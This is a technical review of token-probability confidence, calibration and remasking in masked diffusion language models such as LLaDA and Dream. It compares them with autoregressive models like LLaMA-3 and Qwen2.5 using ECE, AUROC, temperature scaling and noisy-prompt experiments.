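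A wrong word can mislead a model's other predictions more than a mask does. Yao gave the model the sentence "I went to \_\_ and visited the \_\_ Tower". With "France" in the first gap, the model predicted "Eiffel" for the second with a probability of 0.97. With a mask in the first gap, that probability was 0.82. With "Japan" there, the model predicted "Tokyo" with a probability of 0.91. If "Japan" is the mistake, masking it removes the misleading clue even before the model finds the right word.

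Yao therefore changed the program to remask visible tokens with a probability below 0.3. Each position could be remasked only once, and each step could remask at most a quarter of the eligible tokens. Scores on nine of twelve benchmarks changed by less than half a point. CMATH, the Chinese elementary-school math test, rose from 82.33 to 88.25 and an instruction-following test rose from 73.01 to 74.12, while the coding test HumanEval+ fell from 64 to 61. Yao suggests that HumanEval+ fell because code contains tokens that look doubtful in isolation but are essential to the syntax.

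Most of the CMATH gain came from fixing garbled answers. In 155 of the 194 wrong answers under the old rule, the model had reasoned its way to the right number but then written it incorrectly, for example as 188 instead of 18. Remasking fixed 92 of these, while reasoning errors fell only from 39 to 38. Overall, remasking corrected 104 answers and made 39 previously correct ones wrong. Yao's other method, which retrained the model on its own drafts, raised CMATH by almost as much, perhaps by fixing the same kind of error.

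The result also says little about how precisely token probability locates errors. On the 100 problems that Yao used to choose the settings, the program remasked 69 tokens per answer, in answers of about 334 tokens. At that rate it would remask about 76,000 tokens over the whole benchmark to correct 104 answers. Most of those tokens were presumably fine. (Those 100 problems came from the test set itself, and the gain on them was 12 points, twice the gain on the full set.)

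### Testing a token against a changed context

CoRe (Zhai, Mollah and colleagues, February 2026) looks for tokens that depend too much on particular neighbors. It masks a group of candidate positions in an extra pass and checks which of the original tokens become less probable. The same pass supplies the replacement token. *Remask, Don't Replace* (2026) gives the default as 32 candidates at a time, with one revision per pass.

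Masking several tokens at once could expose errors that support each other, such as the two matching 74s in the multiplication example. But correct tokens sometimes depend on their neighbors too. A person's name may be predictable only because it appears earlier in the text, so it will look fragile if the program hides both mentions. Yao similarly objects that the result may depend more on which neighbors the model has already filled than on whether the token is right.

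CoRe's reported gain is 1.29 points on LLaDA-8B-Base, and *Remask, Don't Replace* measured a gain of 0.53 after adapting it to LLaDA2.1-mini. *CoDR* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that CoRe lowered the average over four benchmarks by about one point on both LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B. Both of these later papers propose competing methods, so CoRe may perform somewhat better than their tests suggest.

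Wu and colleagues' method also uses token probability. After each block, the program masks every other token, then the remaining ones, and records how likely the model finds each original token. It remasks those whose probability has fallen since the model wrote them. To see whether this choice matters, they compared it with other ways of remasking roughly 50 tokens per answer on LLaDA-8B:

| Tokens to remask | Share that changed (HumanEval) | HumanEval | GSM8K, 500 questions |
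|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 42.68 | 76.00 |
| Random | 0.21% | 42.68 | 76.00 |
| Lowest current probability | 4.83% | 42.68 | 76.80 |
| Probability has fallen | 3.72% | 43.90 | 77.40 |

Random remasking changes almost nothing, because the model writes the same token back more than 99% of the time. Low-probability tokens are over twenty times as likely to change when remasked. The lowest-probability rule changes more tokens per HumanEval answer than the falling-probability rule (about 2.3 against 1.9) but solves no additional tasks. The falling-probability rule gains two tasks on HumanEval and seven questions on GSM8K, so its advantage is small.

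Random remasking gains nothing here but almost six points in Kim and colleagues' experiment at 1,024 steps. Wu and colleagues remask after a block is complete, when nearly all the surrounding tokens are already fixed. Kim and colleagues remask while the block still has blanks, so even a random choice changes the context the model uses to fill in the rest. A random baseline therefore has to be measured separately in each setup.

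### Finding planted errors without improving the output

In *Training-Free Self-Correction for Multimodal Masked Diffusion Models*, Ouyang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested Lumina-DiMOO, which generates both images and text from tokens. They planted wrong tokens in 2,000 samples, and the model assigned them clearly lower probabilities than correct ones. Its token probability therefore looks useful for detecting planted errors.

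Remasking the tokens with the lowest current probability left the score on GenEval, which checks whether images match their prompts, unchanged at 0.86. Summing each token's log-probabilities over many steps and remasking the tokens with the lowest totals raised it to 0.90, compared with 0.87 for ReMDM. Ouyang and colleagues conclude that the total identifies wrong tokens better than current probability does, and the errors they planted do rank lower by the total in the second half of generation.

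The rule may also help because it tends to remask old tokens, which the model wrote when it had the least context. A log-probability is never positive, so a token's total keeps falling for as long as the token remains in the text. Rewriting the oldest tokens might help even if the probabilities carried no information about errors. Comparing the rule with one based on age alone would settle this, but Ouyang and colleagues don't include that comparison.

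The advantage over ReMDM is less clear when the model answers questions about images. The learned-confidence method scores 60.7 against ReMDM's 57.8 on one benchmark, 74.2 against 74.3 on another and 44.0 against 43.4 on a third.

### How overcorrection depends on the number of errors

*DSL-LLaDA* (2026) tests models that rewrite visible tokens without a learned score, and measures separately how often they repair wrong tokens and how often they damage correct ones. When random words replaced 30% of the visible text, XDLM had the highest repair rate but also damaged about one in five correct tokens, while DSL-LLaDA kept more than 98% of the correct tokens. When the errors were factual instead, the main version of DSL-LLaDA tended to leave the text unchanged.

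A model that damages 2% of correct tokens does little harm in a badly corrupted text. If 30 of 100 tokens are wrong, it would spoil one or two good tokens and could repair up to 30 bad ones. But a finished answer might contain only 2 errors in 100 tokens, and at the same rate the model would spoil about two good tokens and could repair at most two bad ones. The damage rate may well be lower in cleaner text, but a model can score very well on a heavily corrupted test and still be of no benefit in normal use.

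A remasking rule can also look better than it is because it uses more computation. Shah, Chakraborty and Gupta (2026), in *CaRE*, found that remasking methods running for a nominal 256 steps used between 257 and 513 passes through the network, while the version without remasking used 128. On 100 HumanEval tasks, remasking the highest-entropy positions solved 31.7%, compared with 28.3% without remasking, but used 3.4 times as many passes. With equal computation, the version without remasking did at least as well. The uncertainty is nearly five points, so the evidence that remasking hurts is weak, but the evidence for its original lead was no stronger.

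Sampling temperature mattered even more on web text. Raising it from 0 to 0.1 lifted MAUVE from 0.66 to 0.98 without any remasking. Shah and colleagues tested no learned scores, but their finding is a reason for caution about PRISM's lead on web text, since the results for random remasking in that comparison come from a different paper. PRISM's comparison on code is more reliable because all the methods use the same number of steps and PRISM needs no extra pass.

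### What a benchmark gain reveals about a score

PRISM's and RemeDi's programs use the scores only to rank tokens, so their benchmark results don't measure calibration. A gain over random remasking can show that the ranking is useful for choosing what to rewrite, provided the random baseline uses the same model and remasks the same number of tokens. PRISM meets both conditions on code at 256 and 512 steps, though with few tasks. Even then, a gain doesn't show that the low-scoring tokens were wrong, because remasking a correct token can help if it lets the model reconsider a neighbor.

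The lack of a gain over random choice at 1,024 steps is just as ambiguous, because PRISM's score may be no worse there than at 512. Random choice may find enough of the errors, or LLaDA may be unable to fix the ones that remain.

The planted-error tests of Zhang and colleagues are more informative here, because they separately measure how well a model locates errors and how well it repairs them. Running the same repair on unaltered programs would also show how often a rewrite breaks working code.

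## Calibration compared with autoregressive models

A score that identifies the right tokens to rewrite may still be useless as a probability. Researchers have tested whether diffusion models' answers with high token probabilities are right as often as those probabilities imply, and some have run autoregressive models on the same questions. Autoregressive models are a natural baseline because people have studied their calibration for much longer, but the versions most people use are overconfident, so they set a fairly low standard.

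### What instruction tuning does

An autoregressive model gives each token a probability as it writes it, and this is the cheapest measure of confidence available. After pretraining on ordinary text, the measure is often fairly accurate. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested what happens to it later. They gave six open models multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, and compared three setups: the base model, the instruction-tuned model, and the instruction-tuned model with its chat template (the markers that divide a conversation into turns). These are the ECEs:

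| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned | With chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

Instruction tuning adds 0.131 to the ECE on average, and the chat template adds another 0.027. Accuracy rises at the same time, by 3.7 and 1.1 percentage points. (The ECE here covers all four options of each question, so a model also has to give the wrong options suitably low probabilities.)

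Wagner and Abend (2026), in *Express Your Doubts*, explain why this should happen with the example of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. A model trained on faithful reports of the tosses should give "heads" a probability of 0.6. A model trained to answer "Which side will it land on?" as accurately as possible should always answer "heads", so its probability for that word should approach 1.0, although it is right only 60% of the time. Pretraining rewards the first behavior, and tuning for good answers pushes toward the second. The argument doesn't depend on generating text from left to right, so it should apply to instruction-tuned diffusion models too.

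Wagner and Abend conclude that token probabilities should not be read as the probabilities of events. They prefer that models include probabilities in their answers, unless developers train a separate estimator. A learned score is a separate estimator, but it meets their requirement only if its training labels record whether something is true. PRISM's score does not meet it, because its labels record whether a token matches a text.

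### The same answers, measured differently

The measured confidence of an autoregressive model also depends heavily on the measurement method. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) kept each model's answers fixed and changed only the text before them. For all 20 combinations of five instruction-tuned models and four question sets, they measured the answers' token probabilities once after the bare question and once after the original prompt, which had asked for a best guess and a probability.

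With the bare question, the average score was 0.149 and the average AUROC was 0.568. With the original prompt, the same answers had an average score of 0.732 and an average AUROC of 0.757. The average ECE hardly changed (0.309 and 0.308), even though the models were underconfident in 18 of the 20 combinations with the bare question and overconfident in all 20 with the original prompt.

Kim and Kang compared token probabilities with stated confidence. The wording of the instruction affected this comparison most, and moving the label "Answer:" from the user's turn to the model's had little effect. Their five models include Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, which are also the autoregressive models in the comparisons with diffusion models.

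Calibration also depends on which tokens go into the average. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (Ma, Schell and colleagues, 2026) tested five autoregressive models on three sets of math problems. In all 15 combinations, averaging over the whole solution gave a lower ECE than averaging over the final answer alone. With Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, ECE was 0.053 for the whole solution and 0.166 for the final answer. The reasoning usually settles the final number before the model writes it, so that number gets a probability near 1 whether or not the reasoning was sound. Averaging over the whole solution also counts the steps where the model gave its tokens lower probabilities.

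The same model had an ECE of 0.457 on GSMHard, a harder set, even with the whole-solution average. Its accuracy there was 0.350, compared with 0.824 on GSM8K, and its confidence did not fall nearly enough to match. An ECE therefore applies only to the questions it was measured on, and a model can look much better calibrated because the questions are easy for it.

### One side visible or both

An autoregressive model and a diffusion model could give the same text very different scores even if both were perfect. Yuan and colleagues point out that an autoregressive model's token probabilities multiply to the probability of the whole text, while diffusion models generally do not factor the text's probability this way, and many can provide only a bound on it. They distinguish the calibration of token predictions at each step from the calibration of the finished text.

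In the multiplication example, the two matching 74s occur in one solution out of 1,000. An ideal autoregressive model conditions only on the preceding text, so it gives the first 74 a probability of 0.001 and the second 1.0. Their geometric mean is 0.03, low enough to be a clear warning. An ideal diffusion model that scores the finished text gives both numbers 1.0.

The alternative is to record each token's probability when the program unmasks it. In this example, that would catch the error if the program filled in one number at a time. But the program tends to unmask a token when its probability is high, whereas an autoregressive model has to commit to each word in turn, even a difficult one. *Unsure but Certain* (Yadav et al., August 2026) notes that the program eventually scores every position, so it changes only the timing of each measurement and does not discard the low ones. Still,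 a later measurement is usually higher.

Neither procedure matches the autoregressive score. An evaluator can use the same averaging formula for both kinds of model, but the numbers being averaged measure different things.

### LLaDA and Dream against LLaMA-3 and Qwen2.5

The most direct comparison of diffusion and autoregressive models is *Beyond the Bidirectional Promise* (Yadav, Patro and Agneeswaran, July 2026). It pairs LLaDA-8B with LLaMA-3-8B and Dream-7B with Qwen2.5-7B, all in their instruction-tuned versions. Each model answered 200 questions each from TriviaQA (factual questions), GSM8K, and ARC-Challenge (multiple-choice science questions).

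| Task | Model | Accuracy | Mean confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | LLaDA-8B | 0.185 | 0.999 | 0.814 | 0.617 |
| | LLaMA-3-8B | 0.545 | 0.837 | 0.292 | 0.627 |
| | Dream-7B | 0.220 | 0.990 | 0.740 | 0.707 |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.400 | 0.852 | 0.535 | 0.681 |
| GSM8K | LLaDA-8B | 0.625 | 0.976 | 0.351 | 0.681 |
| | LLaMA-3-8B | 0.460 | 0.821 | 0.362 | 0.527 |
| | Dream-7B | 0.190 | 0.983 | 0.183 | 0.516 |
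| | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.825 | 0.911 | 0.131 | 0.569 |
| ARC-Challenge | LLaDA-8B | 0.860 | 1.000 | 0.140 | 0.772 |
| | LLaMA-3-8B | 0.840 | 0.768 | 0.077 | 0.520 |
| | Dream-7B | 0.815 | 0.994 | 0.144 | 0.745 |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.900 | 0.873 | 0.118 | 0.706 |

The diffusion models have higher mean confidence in all six pairings, worse ECE in five, and better AUROC in four. Yadav and colleagues conclude that diffusion models are systematically overconfident, but that their confidence still helps to tell right answers from wrong ones.

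The ECE gap between LLaDA and LLaMA-3 on TriviaQA overstates their difference in confidence. LLaDA's ECE is 0.522 higher, but its mean confidence is only 0.162 higher. The other 0.360 arises because LLaDA answers far fewer questions correctly. On GSM8K, LLaDA's confidence is again about 0.16 higher, but its accuracy is higher by almost the same amount, so the two ECEs are nearly equal. Mean confidence is therefore a more stable measure than ECE of how the families differ. For the diffusion models it is above 0.97 in every case, whether they answer a fifth of the questions correctly or most of them.

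The Dream figures can't all be correct. ECE is never smaller than the difference between mean confidence and accuracy, because errors in opposite directions can cancel in the overall averages but not in ECE. With a mean confidence of 0.983 and an accuracy of 0.190, Dream's ECE on GSM8K must be at least 0.793. The published value is 0.183, which would fit an accuracy of about 0.80. Dream's other two ECEs are also slightly too low for the accuracies listed, while all of LLaDA's figures fit exactly.

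The accuracies and the calibration figures may come from different runs. Yadav and colleagues warn that Dream's default sampling method cuts performance on long answers to a third or a quarter, and they mention correcting Dream's sampler at some point in the project. A drop in accuracy from 0.80 to 0.190 is about what the default method would cause. Dream has a worse ECE than Qwen2.5 on GSM8K either way, so the count of five out of six still holds, but the GSM8K row is weak evidence of the gap's size.

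The AUROC results are also less clear than the count of four suggests. By a standard approximation, an AUROC measured on 200 questions has a standard error of around 0.04 to 0.06. Four of the six differences are between 0.01 and 0.053, so they could easily be noise. The two large differences are LLaDA's leads over LLaMA-3 on GSM8K and ARC-Challenge, where LLaMA-3's confidence ranks its answers barely better than chance.

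Finally, the four models here had different instruction-tuning recipes, so the models in each pair differ in more than how they generate text. Instruction tuning alone changed the ECE of Gemma 3 4B by 0.32 in Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' tests. Testing the base versions of all four models would show how much of the diffusion models' overconfidence was there before tuning.

### Where the high confidence comes from

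Yadav and colleagues attribute the high confidence to the decoding program, which commits to a token when its probability peaks. That is a reasonable explanation for probabilities recorded during generation, but they compute the scores in their main table afterwards. They run the network once over the finished answer and take the geometric mean of the highest probability at each position.

Such a pass scores only visible positions, where the network's output is untrained and a probability near 1 could come largely from copying the input. Taking the highest probability has the same flaw as P2-Self, because the network may now assign it to a different word from the one in the text.

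Yadav and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation with other definitions of confidence. This table gives the average ECE over the three tasks:

| Model | Highest probability | Probability of the written token | Probability when unmasked | Highest, arithmetic mean | Highest, minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B | 0.433 | 0.390 | 0.385 | 0.434 | 0.360 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 0.187 | 0.187 | 0.187 | 0.211 | 0.567 |
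| Dream-7B | 0.319 | 0.298 | not available | 0.321 | 0.335 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.189 | 0.189 | 0.189 | 0.203 | 0.322 |

The first three columns use the geometric mean. For each autoregressive model, their values are identical because the model always wrote its most probable token and scored it only once. For LLaDA, using the probability of the written token instead of the most probable one lowers the ECE from 0.433 to 0.390, so the network must sometimes assign a higher probability to a different token once the answer is complete. Recording the probability at the moment of unmasking gives almost the same ECE, 0.385. Scoring finished text therefore does not fully explain LLaDA's overconfidence.

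The minimum, which scores an answer by its least certain token, is the only definition of confidence that changes which model in a pair has the lower ECE. It makes LLaMA-3 so underconfident that its ECE rises to 0.567, above LLaDA's. Yadav and colleagues dismiss this definition as degenerate, and for calibration they are right, since almost any long answer contains at least one unpredictable word.

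The first column should match the average ECEs from the main table, but it does only for LLaDA. The main table's ECEs average 0.244 for LLaMA-3, 0.356 for Dream and 0.261 for Qwen2.5. The diffusion model is worse calibrated in both sets of figures, but the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

Padding could add to the effect on short answers. LLaDA fills a fixed number of positions, up to 128 on ARC-Challenge, where the answer is a single letter. If the average includes the unused positions at a probability of 1.0, a letter with a probability of 0.94 gives an answer score above 0.999. The published formula averages over the "final committed sequence" but doesn't specify whether that includes padding. If it does, LLaDA's mean confidence of 1.000 on this task would be a poor measure of its confidence in the letters. Padding would affect the AUROC much less, because it raises all the scores without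 changing their order when every answer has the same length.

The difference is larger on noisy prompts. When Yadav and colleagues corrupted prompts at a rate of 0.30, the highest they tried, the diffusion models' confidence stayed at 0.93 or above even though their accuracy fell sharply. The autoregressive models' confidence fell along with their accuracy.

### The confidence paradox and temperature scaling

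Confidence scores can be high on nearly every answer and still rank the answers usefully. *The Confidence Paradox* (Li, Liu and Zhang, ACL 2026) is named for this combination. According to Yadav and colleagues, it found that the raw confidence of diffusion models on math problems is poorly calibrated but still ranks answers well.

The usual remedy for poor calibration is temperature scaling. A network first computes a raw number z for each word in the vocabulary and then converts these numbers into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides them all by a constant τ before the conversion:

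$$p_v=\frac{\exp(z_v/\tau)}{\sum_u \exp(z_u/\tau)}$$

A τ above 1 makes the probabilities more even, which lowers the highest one. Evaluators choose the τ that minimizes the ECE on a set of graded answers, then apply it to new questions. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), for instance, used 1,000 questions to fit τ and another 1,000 for its main experiments.

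One can apply the same idea to a finished answer score c by dividing its log-odds:

$$c'=\sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{\tau}\log\frac{c}{1-c}\right)$$

This function always rises with c, so applying it keeps every pair of a right and a wrong answer in the same order, and the AUROC cannot change.

In their August study, Yadav and colleagues reproduced the effect with LLaDA on clean GSM8K questions. Temperature scaling cut the ECE from 0.410 to 0.015, and the AUROC stayed at 0.663.

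An ECE as low as 0.015 is easy to achieve. LLaDA's accuracy in that study was 0.560 and its mean confidence was 0.988. With the formula for c′ and a τ of 18, a score of 0.999 becomes 0.59, 0.988 becomes 0.56 and 0.95 becomes 0.54. These values are illustrative, not the ones Yadav and colleagues fitted. Nearly every answer would get a score close to the overall success rate. The scores would be accurate on average, and a user is much better off seeing 0.56 than 0.99, but the user would still learn little about which answers to check.

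Temperature scaling is guaranteed to preserve ranking when applied to a single score or a choice between two options, but it can change the ranking when applied to a whole vocabulary. Suppose one position has two candidate words at 0.60 and 0.40, and another has one word at 0.65 and 35 others at 0.01 each. With a τ of 2, the probabilities of the top words drop to 0.55 and 0.19, so the position that ranked second now ranks first. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* treats AUROC as unaffected by temperature in a test with four options per question, which is probably close to true in practice but not guaranteed.

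A fitted correction may also fail on questions or models it was not fitted on. Ma and colleagues corrected the final-answer confidence of Llama-3.1-8B with isotonic regression, which can fit any non-decreasing curve. A curve fitted on GSM8K lowered the ECE on GSMHard by 0.209, but a curve fitted on GSMHard raised the ECE on GSM8K by 0.189 because it lowered the confidence of answers that were mostly right. Applying a curve fitted on Qwen3-4B to Llama's GSM8K answers raised the ECE by 0.458.

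The August study also shows that a fixed cutoff can exaggerate the difference between the families. On clean GSM8K questions, all of LLaDA's wrong answers and 78% of Dream's scored above 0.95, compared with 2% of LLaMA-3's and 8% of Qwen2.5's. Yadav and colleagues then gave each model its own cutoff, apparently the one that accepts 80% of its answers. These cutoffs accepted 74% of LLaDA's wrong answers, 72% of both Dream's and Qwen2.5's, and 55% of LLaMA-3's. LLaDA, Dream and Qwen2.5 were almost equally poor at rejecting mistakes, even though the raw scores of the first two were much higher than Qwen2.5's.

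### Two studies with opposite results for LLaMA-3

LLaMA-3 does best in that last comparison, yet its confidence ranked GSM8K answers at close to chance in the July study. The same three researchers ran both studies, with models of the same names, on clean questions from the same benchmark. These are the AUROCs:

| Model | July | August |
|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B | 0.681 | 0.664 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 0.527 | 0.741 |
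| Dream-7B | 0.516 | 0.565 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.569 | 0.624 |

LLaDA leads LLaMA-3 by 0.154 in July and trails it by 0.077 in August. Averaged over the two models in each family, the diffusion models lead by 0.05 in July and trail by 0.07 in August.

Nearly all of the conflict between the July and August studies comes from LLaMA-3. The July study used 200 questions and the August study used 400, so some change is normal, and chance could easily explain LLaDA's difference of 0.017. LLaMA-3's AUROC rose by 0.214, more than four times the expected standard error of the difference between two samples of these sizes.

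The studies also measured diffusion confidence differently. In July, Yadav and colleagues scored the finished text, and in August they recorded each token's probability when the program unmasked it. This difference can't explain the change in LLaMA-3, because a model that writes from left to right and always picks its top choice gives each token the same probability during generation as it does afterward. The difference also seems to have had little effect on LLaDA's ranking.

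That leaves the prompts, the choice of tokens to average, the limit on answer length and the grading. Kim and Kang's results show that a different prompt can shift an AUROC by about this much. The grading may also be at fault, because LLaMA-3 solved only 46% of the problems in July, whereas Ma and colleagues measured 82% for Llama-3.1-8B and 78% for Llama-3.2-3B, a later model less than half the size. The July prompt includes an instruction to write the final number after "####", and a grader that expects this format might reject correct answers that lack it.

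Such mistakes would move the AUROC toward 0.5. Suppose LLaMA-3 solved 78% of the problems but the grader accepted only 46%, and the rejected correct answers scored like the accepted ones. Then 59% of the answers marked wrong would be right, and a true AUROC of 0.74 would be measured as 0.60. LLaMA-3's July ECE of 0.362 would also be far too high, since its mean confidence of 0.821 would be close to its true accuracy of 78%. This is a guess about the cause, and it wouldn't account for the whole drop in AUROC. But the low measured accuracy is a reason to give LLaMA-3's July AUROC less weight than the August one.

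Yadav and colleagues are cautious in comparing the families in the August study. They note that the two kinds of score are constructed differently, that their statistical tests apply to these four models rather than to diffusion models in general, and that the results on clean text are inconsistent, since Qwen2.5 ranks below LLaDA. They suggest that their AUROC for LLaDA is lower than Li, Liu and Zhang's because they used a smaller generation budget and computed the score differently. It is fairly well established that diffusion models' raw token probabilities on clean text are higher and need more correction, but it is still unclear which family ranks its answers better.

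### What a learned score would add

These results all concern token probability. As of December 2026, no one appears to have compared the calibration of a learned score, such as RemeDi's or PRISM's, with that of an autoregressive model. The token-probability results are a poor basis for predicting the outcome.

In a correct answer of ten tokens, suppose five could each be replaced by one equally good word. A perfectly trained PRISM model would score those five tokens 0.5 and the rest about 1.0, giving a geometric mean of 0.71. A perfectly trained RemeDi model would score every token almost exactly 1.0, because none of the words looks like a random replacement. PRISM might therefore seem underconfident and RemeDi overconfident on the same set of correct answers, purely because their training labels differ.

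A fair test would run a LLaDA model with a learned score on a few hundred GSM8K questions and score each answer twice, once from the learned scores and once from the token probabilities. An autoregressive model would answer the same questions under the same grading. Since rescaling can bring the ECE of almost any score close to zero, the evaluators should fit a correction for each score on separate questions and then compare the scores mainly by AUROC. If the learned score ranked answers no better than LLaDA's own token probabilities, the extra layers would give readers no further help in deciding which answers to trust, even if they helped the program decide what to rewrite.

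## Conditions in which confidence stays high and answers go wrong

Several experiments have found that diffusion models' confidence can stay high when their answers go wrong. All of them measured ordinary token probability, and no one appears to have repeated them with a learned score. Any prediction of how RemeDi's or PRISM's score would behave therefore has to rest on its training target.

### Misspelled prompts

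In their August study, Yadav and colleagues gave LLaDA 400 GSM8K questions twice, once clean and once with some neighboring letters swapped.

| | Clean | Swapped letters |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.560 | 0.373 |
| Mean confidence | 0.988 | 0.982 |
| ECE | 0.428 | 0.610 |
| AUROC | 0.666 | 0.575 |

On the noisy prompts, accuracy fell by 0.187 but confidence fell by only 0.006, and right answers scored just 0.0022 higher on average than wrong ones. A gap this small, which Yadav and colleagues call useless, could still separate right from wrong perfectly if, for example, every right answer scored 0.990 and every wrong one 0.988. The drop in AUROC is better evidence that the noise made confidence worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones.

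Temperature scaling cut the ECE from 0.610 to 0.133 and left the AUROC at 0.575. It probably couldn't have lowered the ECE much further, because dividing a score's log-odds by a positive constant never moves the score from above 0.5 to below it, and LLaDA was right only 37% of the time. If every score went to 0.5, the ECE would still be 0.127.

How far the AUROC falls on GSM8K depends on the type and rate of noise. The main result of 0.575 comes from swapping letters at a rate of 0.15 and is the lowest of seven conditions. The average over four random draws of that same noise was 0.600. Swap rates of 0.05 and 0.10 gave 0.627 and 0.614, and a rate of 0.30 gave 0.671, as high as on clean prompts. Wrong keys, extra letters and missing words gave values between 0.589 and 0.652. Ranking was worse on ARC-Challenge, with an AUROC of 0.483 under swapped letters. The July study had measured 0.772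 there on clean questions, although it computed confidence differently.

Yadav and colleagues also tested real misspellings from a Wikipedia list, which left all the numbers in the input intact. The AUROC was 0.633 and the accuracy was 0.765. Misspellings can hardly have raised accuracy from the clean test's 0.560, so the two tests must have used different settings, and their AUROCs may not be comparable.

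### Why 99.2% is less alarming than it looks

These are the results for all four models with swapped letters:

| Model | AUROC | Change from clean | Wrong answers scoring above 0.95 | Wrong answers above the model's own cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B | 0.575 | −0.089 | 99.2% | 77.7% |
| Dream-7B | 0.540 | −0.025 | 18.0% | 77.5% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 0.628 | −0.113 | 2.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.612 | −0.012 | 8.9% | 75.6% |

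As on clean prompts, the difference between LLaDA's 99.2% and LLaMA-3's 2.2% mostly reflects the range each model's scores fall in. LLaDA's right answers also score above 0.95, so the 99.2% doesn't show whether its scores distinguish wrong answers from right ones. Temperature scaling reduces the 99.2% to 0.4% without changing which of any two answers scores higher.

The last column again uses a separate 80% cutoff for each model. A cutoff unrelated to correctness would accept about 80% of the wrong answers, and all four models do only slightly better. The 99.2% still matters to a user who reads the raw score as a probability.

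Dream is an exception to the pattern of confidence staying high. The share of its wrong answers that scored above 0.95 was 77.8% on clean prompts but only 18.0% on noisy ones. The fall in its scores may have been small, though, since a shift from 0.96 to 0.94 would cross that threshold.

In tests by Yadav and colleagues, noise reduced ranking ability by an average of 0.057 in the two diffusion models and 0.063 in the two autoregressive ones, with the largest loss in LLaMA-3. These results don't support their conclusion that noise reduces ranking ability more in diffusion models. The autoregressive models rank better under noise in all four pairings, but they were also ahead on average with clean prompts. Of the four differences under noise, only LLaMA-3's lead over Dream is statistically significant.

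### Solving a different problem

Yadav and colleagues suggest that the model turns a garbled prompt into a coherent problem and solves that problem consistently. Its confidence stays high because token probability reflects how coherent the answer is, not whether it answers the question the user meant to ask.

This can happen when the noise changes a number. If "Tom had 12 apples and baked 6" becomes "Tom had 21 apples and baked 6", the right answer to the altered question is 15, but the reference answer is still 6. Only 46% of the noisy prompts kept all their numbers. On those prompts the AUROC was 0.550, no better than on the rest, so altered numbers are not the main reason for the poor ranking.

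In a more direct test of the explanation, LLaDA rewrote each prompt it had got wrong as a clean problem and then tried to solve its own version. If it had silently solved an altered problem the first time, it should often restate that problem and reach the same wrong answer. It reached the same wrong answer for 27.2% of its errors, the correct answer for 23.3%, and something else for the other half or so.

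LLaDA's 27.2% repeat rate is weak evidence that its confident errors come from solving an altered problem. The rewriting step can introduce new mistakes, so the figure may be too low, but there is also no baseline from clean prompts, where some wrong answers would recur for ordinary reasons such as a misunderstood question. LLaMA-3 repeated 26.9% of its confident errors, so solving an altered problem can't explain why LLaDA is more confident. Yadav and colleagues interpret the similar rates as a sign that both models handle the garbled text alike and that only LLaMA-3's confidence falls in response. A simpler explanation is that LLaDA's confidence is close to 0.99 on nearly everything, including its mistakes on clean prompts, and noise barely changes it.

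They also trained LLaDA to make the same predictions for a noisy prompt as for its clean version. On the 400 test prompts, accuracy rose from 0.372 to 0.405 and AUROC from 0.575 to 0.637. They say this recovered accuracy but not ranking, although AUROC regained about two thirds of what it had lost. The test set is too small to tell whether ranking improved.

A learned score would probably fail here too. PRISM's ideal score for 15 would be high because 15 fits a prompt about 21 apples perfectly. RemeDi learns to detect random words, and a consistent solution to the wrong problem contains none.

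Training on misspelled prompts paired with the intended answers might help. If the original number was 12 in half of the training texts that read "21 apples", PRISM's ideal score for the first token that depends on this number would be about 0.5. A detector trained on the network's internal activity distinguished clean prompts from noisy ones with an AUROC of 0.986, so the network does have information about the noise.

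### Writing the answer before the working

LLaDA normally writes in blocks from left to right. If the program may fill any position in the answer, it tends to fill the end too early. In *Reliable Parallel Decoding in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, He, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that while the answer is still empty, confidence is highest near its two ends. In one of their examples, the model wrote a total of $1330 before doing the addition, and the correct total was $1430. Making the program leave the final answer until last raised accuracy from 57.0% to 62.3%. Requiring the numbers in each calculation to be filled in before its result raised it to 72.0%.

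Removing the blocks lowered LLaDA's GSM8K accuracy from 76.4% to 54.6% and Dream's from 81.7% to 35.6%. He et al. recovered the lost accuracy without blocks by filling a position only once the total entropy of all the blanks to its left was low enough. With this rule alone, LLaDA reached 78.9% and Dream 81.9%.

The choice of entropy was based on an experiment with 2,000 worked arithmetic problems. The model had to predict each final answer in one pass, with the answer and some digits of the working masked. On problems that LLaDA sometimes got right and sometimes wrong, with 32 digits masked, it got 39.0% of answers wrong when the missing digits were hard to predict and 10.5% when they were easy. The comparison did not hold the answer's own probability constant, so that probability may also have been lower in the hard cases. The experiment therefore shows that uncertain working leads to wrong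 answers, but not how far the model's confidence fails to reflect this.

The end-of-text token causes part of the problem. In *When Confidence Misleads* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026), LLaDA filled 256 positions in any order. About two thirds of its output was end-of-text tokens, and its GSM8K accuracy was 14.9%. Accuracy fell from 32.5% with 32 steps to 3.0% with 256. With more steps, LLaDA fills fewer positions at each one, so it follows the confidence ranking more strictly.

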